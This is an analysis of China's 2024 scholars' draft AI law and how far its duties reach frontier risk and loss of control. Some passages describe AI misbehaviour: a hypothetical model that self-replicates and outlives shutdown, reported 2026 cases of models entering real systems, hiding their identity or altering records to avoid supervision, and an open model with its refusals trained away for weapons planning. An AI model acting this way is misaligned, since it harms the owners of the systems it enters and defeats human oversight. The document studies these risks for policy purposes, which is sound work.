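# Frontier risk in the 2024 scholars' draft of China's Artificial Intelligence Law

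## The draft, its authors and the meaning of frontier risk

In March 2024, seven Chinese experts published a proposal for a national law on artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2024), by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, is subtitled "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". It is called the "CUPL draft" after the China University of Political Science and Law, where the lead author, Zhang Linghan, is a professor. The draft would place special duties on what it calls critical AI, a category that includes large AI models. It would also have developers of broadly capable AI use value alignment, technical work to make a model's behaviour fit human values and intentions. The draft is not binding and is evidence only of expert thinking. China still had no comprehensive AI law in November 2026.

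### What a scholars' draft is

China's cabinet, the State Council, prepares many of the bills that go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. On 6 June 2023 the State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for the year, with 17 bills for the Standing Committee to consider. The AI law was in a separate group of 34 bills that the government was "preparing to submit", according to the list of projects under the plan, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023). The list has a ministry or agency as drafter for each of the 17 bills but for none of the 34, and the government did not say when it would work on the AI law.

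When the Chinese government announces a law, one or more groups of scholars may write their own version, according to Webster and Zhou in *Forum*, a collection of commentaries from Stanford University's DigiChina project. They write that the scholars' influence sometimes shows in the official draft that the legislature later publishes for comment. Two or three such versions usually precede an important law, according to Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. For the AI law, a team under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution, published first, in August 2023. The CUPL draft followed seven months later. *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), by the law firm Akin, describes it as a text for the public and the legislature to consider, and calls the timeline for an actual law uncertain.

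Even a scholars' draft written at official request may have little effect on the law China eventually passes. In the early 2000s a government office asked a team of scholars to work on privacy law, and the team produced a draft in 2005. The effort then stalled for years. By the time officials took it up again in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that, as Webster and Zhou report, little of the 2005 text is visible in the Personal Information Protection Law that took effect in 2021. The AI law may be going the same way. In April 2026, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* reported that an official in the legislature's research office was still setting out an approach to the subject. The CUPL draft is therefore much better evidence of what well-connected experts thought worth proposing in early 2024 than of what Chinese law will contain.

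### The drafters and their purpose

The drafting group can fairly be called well connected. Besides Zhang Linghan, it had two full professors, Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law and Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law. Three more members were associate professors: Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law, and Xu Xiaoben of Zhongnan University of Economics and Law. The last member, Cheng Ying, is a senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research body. Akin's note leaves Cheng out by crediting the draft to "seven law schools".

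Zhang sits on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Global Times counts her as one of only two Chinese experts among the 39 people listed in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. In China, she is an expert member of technology committees at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Public Security, according to TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024). By February 2026 she was dean of CUPL's School of Artificial Intelligence and Law, China Daily reported. Posts like these let a scholar put her views to officials, but they do not make her proposals government policy.

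Zhang had also encountered the arguments about very advanced AI before the draft came out. She co-chairs the policy and law working group of China's AI Industry Alliance. On 21 January 2024, eight weeks before the release, that group and a CAICT research office held a seminar on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The speakers discussed China's future AI law and current alignment research, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

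Zhang's comments to the press were more general. She told Global Times that the draft could help to prevent security risks, guide the "healthy, orderly and benevolent development" of the industry and present China's ideas on AI governance to the world, and that it offered directions for future legislation. She was plainer about priorities in her article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What kind of AI law does China need?") (Zhang, 2024), where she wrote that the law should aim to promote development and take the form of general provisions, with the system filled in step by step.

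Cheng Ying contrasted the Chinese proposal with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI into four levels of risk and bans some uses. Cheng told Global Times that the Chinese proposal "only focuses on regulating key AI", meaning critical AI. Cheng is right that the heavier duties fall on a narrower group, but Articles 41 to 49 would also put duties on all developers or all providers of AI products and services, including a risk assessment before release.

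The drafters had different priorities. Six of the seven returned to the subject in May 2024 in *人工智能法* ("Artificial intelligence law"), a set of short essays for a Beihang University journal (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Yang Jianjun wanted safety to be a value throughout the law. Zhao Jingwu, writing with Zhou Ruijue, thought that the first goal was to promote innovation and that scholars often overlook it. The two also judged that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and easy to classify, even after the release of stronger products such as Claude and Sora, and that these products had done nothing far beyond what legislators could imagine. Drafters who hold this view have little reason to write rules for catastrophic risks.

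### How the text is built

The draft has nine chapters and 96 articles. Article 1 says the law aims to promote innovation and the healthy development of the AI industry, regulate the development, provision and use of AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect the rights of individuals and organisations. The rest of Chapter 1 sets out general principles. Chapter 2, on development and promotion, is the longest, with 18 articles on subjects such as computing power, data, open-source software, tax credits and training. Chapter 3 covers users' rights. Chapter 4 sets out the obligations of developers and providers, with a separate section of eight articles on critical AI, and Chapter 5 covers supervision. Chapter 6 deals with particular uses, including courts, medicine, news and self-driving cars. Its last provision, Article 77, is the only one that sets duties specifically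 for general AI. The last three chapters cover international cooperation, legal liability and supplementary provisions. Article 96 leaves the date of entry into force blank.

### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is the risk of very large harm from the most capable AI models. The phrase comes from the wider debate about AI safety and does not occur in the English translation of the draft.

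One is misuse, in which a model follows the instructions of a user who wants to cause mass harm. For example, a person with no training in biology might use a model to work out how to make and spread a dangerous pathogen.

The other is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Suppose a company gives a model a long task and internet access. The model copies itself to outside computers, against instructions, and the copies keep running after the company shuts down the original. This could happen even if no user meant any harm.

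Chinese experts were discussing both dangers when the draft appeared. On 10 and 11 March 2024, less than a week before its release, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines for AI development. Issue 13 of AI Safety in China lists these as help with building weapons (including biological and chemical ones), cyberattacks, autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking and deception. In the same month Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who is influential in policy circles, said that countries obviously share a worry about losing control of AI. Concordia AI found that the draft "suggests some concern with frontier AI risks", a cautious verdict that rests mainly on the provisions for critical AI and value alignment.

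An AI law deals mostly with more ordinary harms, such as a hiring tool that discriminates, a chatbot that leaks personal data or a car that fails to brake. A legal system can handle much of this harm afterwards, through complaints, compensation and fines. Those remedies are of little use when the harm is enormous or irreversible. A rule against frontier risk therefore has to work before a model is released and, in the case of loss of control, perhaps during development, when the model has no outside users yet.

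The models at issue are mostly foundation models. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI writes in the DigiChina forum that the term commonly refers to models that are trained on large amounts of data and can serve many different applications. A company might build a tutoring service, a coding tool and a medical assistant on the same model. The CUPL draft does not define the term, although Article 50 counts foundation models above some unstated size as critical AI.

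### Two Chinese terms that English readers can misread

The first is 安全 (*ānquán*), which can mean either "safety" or "security". English speakers who work on AI often use "safety" to mean that a system does not cause harm, including by its own behaviour, and "security" to mean that outsiders cannot attack or steal it. Most foreign readers use the May 2024 English version from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Its translator chose one word or the other case by case and said so in a note. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has a copy of CSET's translation titled *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). This copy uses both words in several places where the May 2024 version uses one.

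| Article | CSET version of May 2024 | Copy in AGORA |
|---|---|---|
| 4, on what the state assures | safety | safety and security |
| 8, on the duty to protect AI | security | safety and security |
| 31, on citizens' digital skills | security assurance | safety and security assurance |
| 34, on warnings to users about privacy | safety risks | safety or security risks |

According to the translator's note, 安全 can be translated as either "security" or "safety", and the choice can change how a duty looks in English. In the May 2024 version, developers and providers of critical AI must carry out a yearly "security risk assessment" (Article 54), while developers of general AI must carry out regular "safety assessments" (Article 77). The English words alone don't show that the first is a test against hackers and the second a test of dangerous behaviour, though an English reader could easily take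 them that way.

Yang Jianjun's essay uses 安全 (safety or security) broadly. Drawing on a Chinese white paper on AI standards, he lists the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data, resistance to attack, reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy. He then adds national security and the security of technological development itself. Reliability, which he explains as continuing to work towards set goals in adverse conditions, comes closest to covering loss of control, but a model could reliably pursue its set goal and still resist correction. Zhang's essay quotes a line from a press report of Premier Li Qiang's 2023 meeting with German business leaders, 不发展是最大的不安全, or roughly "not developing is the greatest insecurity", which makes 安全 a reason to build AI faster.

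So a duty to ensure 安全 could cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen. But unless a regulator wrote more precise standards, a company could also argue that data protection and content filters satisfied the same duty.

The second term is 通用人工智能, which translators can render as "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". Article 94 defines it as AI with "broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields". Unlike many Western definitions of AGI, this one does not mention human intelligence, so CSET's translator preferred "general AI". But the translation still uses "AGI" in Article 17, on research, and throughout Article 77, on value alignment. Someone who reads only Article 77 in English is likely to think it concerns a future machine with human-level abilities.

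The definition in Article 94 is based on breadth of ability, which is a poor guide to danger. A chatbot that can write code, translate contracts and explain a blood test has broad abilities in several fields, so the article plausibly covers products that were already on the market in 2024. Even a weak all-purpose assistant might qualify, while a powerful model built only to design proteins probably would not, regardless of what a malicious user could do with it.

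The draft's aims and definitions are worded too loosely to determine how much protection it would give. That depends on whether its duties cover catastrophic harm and loss of control or only the ordinary risks of faulty products and insecure systems.

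## What the draft requires of developers of powerful models

Zhang and colleagues' draft would impose some duties on everyone who develops or provides AI products and services, heavier duties on developers and providers of critical AI, and a few separate duties on developers of general AI. A company can be both a developer and a provider.

An imaginary case illustrates the duties. A company in Shanghai trains a large model that can write, translate and program. It keeps the model on its own servers and sells access from March, so it is both developer and provider. Most customers use an app, but one software firm builds a coding assistant on the model and sells it to its own customers. In November, criminals use the coding assistant to break into hospital computers, forcing hospitals in several cities to cancel operations. Three weeks earlier, an engineer at the Shanghai company had noticed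 someone using the model to write break-in tools and told a manager, who did nothing.

Suppose that the CUPL draft were in force throughout. (In reality the National People's Congress had AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but had published no official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.)

### Before the release

Article 41 applies both while the company is developing the model and after it starts selling access. The company must take organisational and technical measures to prevent security incidents. It must regularly check its software, hardware and open-source frameworks for weaknesses, watch for attacks in real time and keep logs. Its countermeasures must be appropriate to the size and probability of the risk, the state of technology and the cost. This standard is sensible for most hazards, but nobody can reliably estimate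 the probability of a rare disaster, and a company that underestimates it can decide that an expensive safeguard is disproportionate.

Before it sells access, the company must also carry out a security risk assessment. Article 42 says that this has to cover:

- possible bias or discrimination;
- the impact on the public interest and on individuals' rights and interests, and security risks;
- whether the company has conducted an ethics review in accordance with law;
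- whether its protective measures are legal, effective and appropriate to the level of risk.

The list does not name any dangerous capability, such as hacking or designing pathogens. Under "security risks", a careful assessor would still test whether the Shanghai model can write hacking tools, but the article does not specifically require this.

The company can do the assessment itself or hire a third party. It must repeat the assessment after any significant change to the product and keep the report for at least three years. Article 42 does not set a passing standard or require the company to send the report to anyone. Unlike the CASS draft, which requires some companies to get a permit, this draft requires none, although Article 49 preserves any licence that other laws require.

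The government would probably know about the model anyway, because providers of certain generative AI services already have to register detailed information with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they start (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*). Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted at least 117 generative AI products registered since August 2023.

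Article 90 requires the developer of a foundation model to sign a contract with those who build on it, setting out what they may do with the model, how the parties will handle risks, and who is liable.

### Which models are critical AI

Article 50 lists four types of critical AI:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure, such as the control systems of a power grid;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights and interests such as life, freedom and dignity;
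- foundation models that have reached "a certain level" of compute, parameters and scale of use;
- other cases set out in laws and administrative regulations.

The Shanghai model would most likely qualify as a large foundation model. The draft does not say what the "certain level" is for compute (computing power), parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts) or use. AI Safety in China called the criteria vague, which is fair.

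Some of this vagueness was probably deliberate. Cheng Ying, the drafter from the research body CAICT, argued in the essays by Yang and colleagues that an AI law should be "coarse rather than detailed" and leave specifics to rules for each industry. Article 61 directs regulators to adjust their grading standards as technology changes, and a figure written into a statute in 2024 would have gone out of date quickly. But a company reading the law could not tell whether it was covered.

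The drafters' essays contain two hints about where the threshold would be set. Zhang describes these models as having reached a certain level of *capability*, which suggests that compute, parameters and use are stand-ins for what a model can do. These are imperfect measures, since a well-trained small model can outperform a larger, older one. Cheng said the disclosure duty in the 2023 US executive order covered only models more capable than GPT-4 and left those already on the market lightly regulated. Cheng wanted a Chinese law to define its scope with similar care. A Chinese threshold at that level would have exempted nearly every model on sale when the draft came out.

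It is also unclear whether a foundation model has to reach the level in compute, parameters and scale of use, or in only one of them. The full English translation uses "and", while AI Safety in China summarises the test with "or". If a model needs all three, the Shanghai model is not critical AI on the day of its release, however capable it is, because hardly anyone is using it yet.

Under Article 62, the state identifies critical AI and announces the results. The draft sets no deadline for this and does not require a company to report that its model has passed the threshold. It is also unclear who would decide what counts as critical AI. The draft creates no new AI agency and relies instead on "main oversight departments", existing government bodies that each supervise AI in their own field. A general-purpose model does not clearly belong to any one field. Cheng's essay cites a British white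 paper on this difficulty. To address it, Article 58 of the draft provides for a national coordination mechanism, which would work with the departments on detailed rules for critical AI.

### What changes after the notice

Once the company receives its notice, it has 7 working days to register on a national AI supervision platform (Article 53). The department has 30 working days to file the registration or ask for more material. The article does not bar the company from selling access in the meantime.

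Wang and colleagues read the draft's obligations for critical AI as starting only after this designation. That is the natural reading, though only the registration duty mentions a notice. Articles 51, 52 and 54 to 57 apply to "developers and providers of critical AI", so a strict regulator might argue that those duties begin when a model meets the definition.

The company must build security measures into the model's planning, construction and use (Article 51), which is hard to do for a model finished before the notice came. The same article requires it to favour secure and trustworthy suppliers and to write and audit rules for data labelling (tagging examples for training). It must also set up a specialised security unit and put a named person in charge of AI protection (Article 52). It must publish that person's contact details and give the department both the name and the contact details.

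At least once a year, the company must assess the model's security risks, promptly fix what it finds and report to the department (Article 54). It can again do the assessment itself. The draft sets no deadline for the first assessment, so in November, five months after the notice, the company could still be within the law without having started.

Article 55 requires the company to tell its users when it finds a security risk, and to design the product so that users can supervise it effectively. Article 56 requires an emergency plan. Under Article 57, a company that merges, splits up or dissolves must tell the department and handle the model as the department instructs, so a dangerous model should not change hands unnoticed.

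Since the company can carry out each of its assessments itself, much depends on the state's checks. Article 62 provides for regular official assessments of critical AI or third-party certification, random inspections and tests, outside audits where necessary, and emergency drills for providers. Article 63 adds a national monitoring and warning system, with an official emergency plan that grades incidents by harm and reach. An official tester who tried in September to get the Shanghai model to produce hacking tools might have found the problem in time.

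The regular assessments might not have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. They are to follow "relevant national standards", and China's first national standard on the security of generative AI, finalised in February 2024, was mostly about content. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the standard mentions deception, self-replication and help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons as long-term risks but sets no concrete measures for them. Its tests of training data are far more exact, requiring a company to check at least 4,000 samples, of which 96% must comply.

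### Article 77, phrase by phrase

Article 77 sets out the duties for general AI in a single sentence. It applies only to developers, so if the Shanghai company had bought the model from a laboratory, the laboratory would have to comply instead.

The developer must "ensure safety and trustworthiness", but the draft sets no standard for doing so. Read literally, "ensure" makes any unsafe behaviour a breach, though a regulator would more likely ask whether the developer had made a reasonable effort.

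It must do so "through value alignment and other technical means", but the draft does not define value alignment. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. According to The State of AI Safety in China, CAICT, where Cheng works, supported this method in a November 2023 paper. CAICT also said in that paper that loss of control of large models could have catastrophic results, so the idea was familiar at one drafter's institution. "Values" can mean many things. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES, a test of value alignment, covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness, and a high score for harmony is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone attack a hospital.

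The next phrase requires "regular safety assessments based on risks and system capabilities". This is the most promising part of the article because no other assessment in the draft depends on what a system can do. A developer that took it seriously would measure how well the Shanghai model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, whether or not any customer had asked it to. The article doesn't specify how often the assessments must take place.

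The developer must also "enhance the transparency and explainability" of its system. The translator notes that the Chinese for explainability, 可解释性, can also mean interpretability. Explainability could mean telling a customer in plain words why the model refused a request, while interpretability could mean studying the model's inner workings to find out what produced the refusal. Interpretability would be more useful against a model that behaves well only when tested. The wording requires some improvement without specifying how much.

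Finally, the developer must report its assessment results to the main oversight department. Article 77 does not specify how the department should respond to a worrying result.

None of this depends on Article 50. A model is critical AI because of its size or use, and the state identifies it. It is general AI because of the breadth of its abilities, with no minimum size and no notice. Zheng Zhifeng, another of the drafters, lists general AI as one of nine special scenarios, next to medicine and self-driving cars. A small all-purpose chatbot could therefore fall under Article 77 alone, and a program that only balances a power grid under Article 50 alone. The Shanghai model falls under both, with Article 77 applying from the start and the critical AI duties probably from June. Its developer has three assessments to keep apart:

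| | Article 42 | Article 54 | Article 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | all developers and providers | developers and providers of critical AI | developers of general AI |
| When | before release and after significant changes | at least once a year | "regular" |
| Subject | four listed topics | security risks, with no list | risks and system capabilities |
| Report to the department | no | yes | yes |

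The draft does not forbid a company from writing one report for all three purposes. Many would want to, since companies already complain, according to Cheng's essay, that evaluations of large models overlap with ethics reviews.

### The incident

The company first fails three weeks before the attack, when the manager takes none of the steps Article 46 requires. Under that article, a provider that discovers users breaking the law must act in good time, for example by warning them, restricting functions or cutting them off. It must also keep records and report to the department.

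When the attack happens, the company has to respond immediately and, if the incident is "major", report it promptly (Article 43). The draft leaves the reporting rules to the departments under the State Council and sets no deadline in hours or days. Because the model is now critical AI, the company must also activate its emergency plan at once, gather information on the risk, take remedial measures and report the incident even if it is not major (Article 56). The software firm is also a developer and provider, so Article 43 applies to it too.

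Article 56 also lets the company halt the service in an emergency, provided it resumes promptly once it has removed the risk. This helps protect the company against complaints from customers who lose the service, but doesn't require it to switch the model off. If the company thought it could contain the attack by closing a few accounts, it could leave the model running, as long as closing them was an appropriate remedy.

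Investigators can then question staff, copy records and inspect the premises (Article 65). They can also seize equipment if they have evidence that it was used for illegal AI activities and the head of their department approves. If a model runs only on its owner's servers, seizing them could take the model out of service.

### Fines and compensation

Article 82 has two levels of penalty. For an ordinary violation, the department orders the company to correct it, issues a warning and confiscates any illegal income. It can fine the company, up to RMB 1 million, only if the company refuses to comply. If an inspector had found in April that the Shanghai company had skipped its assessment before release, the likely result would have been a warning.

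In serious cases, a department at provincial level or above can impose a fine of up to RMB 50 million (about $7 million at the exchange rate of May 2024) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The English text does not specify which limit applies when they differ. For a company with a turnover of RMB 4 billion, 5% is RMB 200 million, four times the fixed limit. The department can also suspend the business and have its licence revoked. The managers directly responsible face fines of RMB 100,000 to 1 million and a possible ban from senior posts.

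The hospitals and their patients will also want compensation. A provider of ordinary AI is liable if it has failed in its duties under the law and someone suffers damage. For critical AI, Article 85 reverses the burden of proof, making the provider liable unless it proves it was not at fault. This greatly helps claimants when the evidence is in the company's own logs. Wang and colleagues describe the rule as holding developers responsible, but the article mentions only providers. A laboratory that trained a model but left another firm to sell it would therefore not be presumed at fault.

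The company could reply that the criminals used the software firm's coding assistant, and that Article 90 makes the developer, provider or user of a product built on a foundation model responsible for that product. The provider of a closed foundation model shares responsibility only if it knew, or should have known, of the illegal activity and failed to act. (Open-source models are exempt.) The hospitals would cite Article 85 to make the company prove its innocence, and the company would respond that Article 90 requires the hospitals to prove its knowledge. The draft does not settle which article prevails. Zhang's essay favours the company, since it puts legal responsibility on those who build on a model and leaves the model's provider with an "appropriate" duty of care.

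In this case, the engineer's warning probably makes the company jointly and severally liable, because it shows that the company knew of the risk. The hospitals can then recover the whole sum from either firm. They could also seek punitive damages under Article 89, which applies in serious cases where the wrongdoer knew of a significant safety risk and did not take the necessary measures. The draft does not set an amount for these damages. Unfortunately, the article also gives companies a reason not to test their models thoroughly, since they can face punitive damages for each risk they know about and do not address. The compulsory assessments reduce this incentive if they are thorough enough to find risks.

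Under Article 93, a company that has set up a risk compliance system and implemented it effectively may get a lower administrative penalty, or none, if it cooperates with investigators, corrects its mistakes and accepts punishment. It may also get a lighter criminal penalty if it admits guilt. This gives companies a reason to build a working safety system before anything goes wrong, and Zhang's essay presents the article as relief from the burden of compliance. The Shanghai company would point to its security unit, its emergency plan and its yearly report. The department would have to decide whether a system in which a manager could ignore a warning for three weeks counts as effective. Even if it does, the company would still owe the hospitals compensation, because the leniency covers only penalties.

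## Does the draft reach catastrophe and loss of control?

The English translation of the draft by Zhang and colleagues does not mention loss of control, catastrophe, biological weapons, deception or self-replication. The draft comes closest to mass harm in Article 81, under which the state would combat the illegal use of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups. Article 18 calls for "independent controllability" in key technologies, but in Chinese policy that phrase (自主可控) usually means not having to rely on foreign suppliers. So the draft covers frontier risk only if its general duties can be read to include it.

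### The case that it does

Concordia AI made this case soon after the release. Its newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced the draft under a headline about "incorporating frontier AI safety concerns". Concordia AI also took the CUPL and CASS drafts together as a sign that China might consider safety measures for frontier AI. In a 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng pointed to several provisions relevant to frontier safety in both drafts, including special requirements for systems above a certain size. Ng also works at Concordia AI, so both sources reflect one organisation's view.

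Under rules already in force, Chinese regulators use registration and self-assessment mainly to protect social stability and data security. Ng's most useful argument was that if regulators became worried about biological weapons, they could ask developers to test for that risk too.

Article 77 of the draft already ties the assessment of general AI to what a system can do, so a department would only have to publish a list of dangerous capabilities for the assessment to cover them. Some tests already existed in 2024. *The State of AI Safety in China* describes Tianjin University's OpenEval, which checks models for power-seeking, and Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench, which has more than 200 questions on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological harm.

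Article 9 is the closest the draft comes to a rule on control. It would require all developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up "human supervision and audit mechanisms". Later articles apply the same idea to particular uses, so that officials, judges and doctors could treat an AI system's decision only as a reference.

The drafters may also have left the dangers unnamed on purpose. In the essays by Yang and colleagues, Zhang Linghan wanted the law to include monitoring and emergency response so that the state could deal with risks that nobody can foresee. A closed list of dangers would make that harder.

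### The case that it does not

The text gives plenty of support for the opposite view, though nobody seems to have argued it at length in print. The nearest published criticism is by Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), who were writing about Chinese AI legislation in general. They found its aims unclear and wanted a definite safety floor, partly to stop safety concerns from spreading everywhere and holding back industry.

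The draft has only one sentence on the safety of general AI. Article 17 would have the state support work on foundation models and on the basic theory of general AI, with no safety condition. Article 25, on support for security technology, lists cybersecurity, data security and algorithmic security but leaves out alignment research.

The provisions on human supervision are also weaker than they look. Article 9 requires supervision "in accordance with law", so what it requires depends on other rules. Article 55 is about helping users supervise critical AI. Users can notice when a chatbot gives a bad answer, but they have little chance of noticing that a model behaves differently when it is being tested.

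The drafters' reasons for the law support the same conclusion. Zhang called China a "leading pursuer" in AI and wanted the law to lighten companies' duties and leave them some room for error. She presented the critical AI category partly as a relief for everyone outside it. Cheng Ying worried that uniform regulation would slow China down further when it already faced American pressure, fragile supply chains and a shortage of original theory. Even Yang Jianjun, who gave safety the most weight, warned against controls strict enough to stifle the technology. He wanted the law to prevent misuses such as social scoring, emotion detection at work and school, and deepfakes.

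Concordia AI is right that regulators could build a serious system of frontier oversight on this text without amending it. But very little in the draft would oblige them to, and a government that cared only about content and data security could also apply it faithfully.

### Thresholds without figures

The size test in Article 50 covers only foundation models, which is a bigger problem than its missing figures. A specialised model for designing pathogens falls outside the test, although Concordia AI's definition of frontier AI includes such models. Such a model might instead qualify as AI with a significant impact on people's lives, but that wording more naturally describes a system that makes decisions about individuals.

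Article 50 lets other laws and administrative regulations add cases, so the State Council could still add biological design tools without going back to the legislature. Zhang defended adjustable grading as a way to keep up with the technology and avoid treating every product alike. Adding cases later works if officials learn of a new danger before someone exploits it, which would require them to be testing for it already.

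### Assessment before release, not before training

Article 42 requires an assessment only before a company provides a product, so the company could train a model for months and then use it internally for months more without having to do one.

The scientists who met in Beijing in the week before the draft's release took a stricter approach. They called for governments to register training runs above certain thresholds, according to AI Safety in China. The signatories included people from two Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and ByteDance. The statement probably came too late to influence the draft, but it shows that the idea had some support in Chinese industry.

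Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, would answer that the law covers training. In the essays by Yang and colleagues, Han argued that China should control the whole chain from development onwards, in contrast to the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems that companies place on the market or put into service. The draft's Articles 41 and 77 do apply to developers.

On Han's account, the law covers development intended to provide AI products and regulates it if the product reaches third parties or the public. Research that produces no product is exempt. The two tests give the same answer for a chatbot company, but they may not for a laboratory that keeps its strongest model to itself and uses it for further research. Such a laboratory could plausibly claim the exemption for the model that most needs monitoring.

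### No explicit power to stop

No article expressly lets a department halt a training run, and none obliges a company to shut down a dangerous model.

The best reply is that a department can order a company to correct any violation. If the department judged that a training run breached the Article 77 duty to ensure safety, the obvious correction would be to stop the run. This is a fair reading, but the department can use this power only if there is a violation. A company that had done every assessment and was still training an alarming model would have a strong case for continuing.

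Article 16 contains the draft's only takeover power. If significant risks arise in the operation of computing infrastructure, a department at provincial level or above can put another operator in charge. An official might use this in an emergency to take control of a data centre where a model was misbehaving. However, the article's stated purpose is to keep the infrastructure running stably, so a company's lawyers would object if anyone tried to use it to switch the machines off.

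### Research and open-source AI

Article 95 exempts scientific research, personal and family use, and "free and open-source AI" from the law. It leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission.

The open-source exclusion has no upper limit on size. A free open-source model could exceed any threshold in Article 50 and still be exempt from the assessment, registration and value alignment requirements that would apply to an equally capable closed model.

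Han's first reason was that university laboratories would struggle with duties such as risk assessment. The second was that people who release open models cannot effectively restrain what others do with them, so extra duties would only damage the open-source community. Cheng Zijiao (程, 2026) made a related point about liability in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*, a commentary for the Beijing News, arguing that strict rules would crush open-source communities and small developers before they hurt the large companies.

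Han's point about control is a good reason not to make a laboratory police its users, but it does little to justify exempting the laboratory from testing. Nobody can recall a model once anyone can download it, so a safety test has to come before release to make much difference. Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, supported open-source development in March 2024 because it makes models easier to check, but he also wanted every future model to go through safety or security certification.

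The exclusion may be narrower than Article 95 suggests. The article excludes free and open-source AI itself, but Han described the exclusion as covering the act of *providing* such AI, which would leave a paid service built on an open model subject to the law. The draft also does not define "open-source", so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if its developer publishes the trained parameters but keeps the training data secret.

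Article 90 separately exempts providers of open-source models from joint liability, and this exception does not include the word "free". On a literal reading, a company could charge for an open-source model, learn that a customer was using it for crime, do nothing, and still escape joint liability under that article.

### The Supreme People's Court's version

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion to guide judges in AI disputes. Because China has no dedicated AI law, the court based the opinion's 24 articles on existing statutes such as the Civil Code, according to its announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026).

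The opinion gives open-source developers conditional protection. An Ranran (安, 2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that judges should weigh the type of licence, its restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed. If a developer gives away some code modules and publicly explains their functions and security risks, a court may find that it is not liable for someone else's infringement. In the accompanying commentary, judges reasoned that developers who give code away earn nothing from the licence and generally cannot control later use, so they should owe a lower duty of care.

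Zhao Jingwu, one of the seven drafters, welcomed this rule in Guangming Online's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026), including its protection for developers when third parties misuse their projects after a public warning. The court's rule is better than the CUPL draft's. A laboratory that knew its open model could help to make a pathogen, and hid this, would keep its exception under Article 90 of the draft but might well lose the exception under the court's rule.

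The scope of the court's rule is uncertain because the rule appears in the opinion's section on intellectual property, and a complete model is much more than "some code modules". The court's judicial committee also wanted judges to restrain developers' drive for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

By then, official statements were using the term "loss of control" (失控). The same newspaper's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) introduces the opinion with a line from Xi Jinping's speech at that year's World AI Conference, where he said that measures to prevent loss of control must improve in good time. But the rules it then describes are about cloned voices, unfair pricing, copyright and car accidents.

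### A model that enters outside systems during a test

In 2026 several AI companies and research institutions disclosed that models had entered real systems during testing. Hu Naying of CAICT discussed these incidents in October in 法治日报's *AI越界警示* ("A warning about AI overreach"). Some models carried on after judging that a target was probably real, and others disguised their identity or altered records to avoid supervision. In its own tests, CAICT found that some frontier models would attack real systems under certain conditions. Hu cautioned that the incidents do not prove a general loss of control, and that some of the tests were run with the protections used in public products switched off.

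Suppose a Chinese company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. An engineer has misconfigured the test network, and the model breaks into a freight firm's server and copies its passwords.

If the company is building a product, the general duties to prevent and respond to security incidents (Articles 41 and 43) apply, but the company has to report the break-in only if the incident counts as "major". Article 77 is probably more useful to the authorities, because the test was a safety assessment of general AI and the company therefore has to report the result however small the damage. The freight firm could claim compensation under Article 86, which makes developers liable for harm from the use of their AI if they have neglected their duties.

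Article 42 does not apply yet, because the company has not released anything. The emergency duties for critical AI probably don't apply either, since nobody outside the company uses the model and the state is unlikely to have identified it as critical. The draft does not require dangerous tests to take place on an isolated network. Nobody would have to warn the freight firm, because Article 55 requires disclosure only to users. If the company persuaded the department that the test was pure research, none of the law would apply.

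Hu's recommendations correspond closely to these gaps. They include clear responsibility for safety in high-risk training and testing, strict network isolation, and the ability to stop a task and withdraw a model's permissions. An expert at Cheng Ying's institute was still asking for such rules more than two years after the draft.

### A free model adapted for weapons work

A laboratory releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The model refuses to discuss dangerous pathogens. A small group downloads it, trains away the refusals, adds virology papers and uses the modified model to plan an attack.

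If the model counts as free and open-source AI, the draft did not require the laboratory to test for this. Article 46, which requires providers to cut off users who break the law, would not help even if it applied, because the group is running the model on its own computers. Victims could not rely on Article 90 to make the laboratory share liability.

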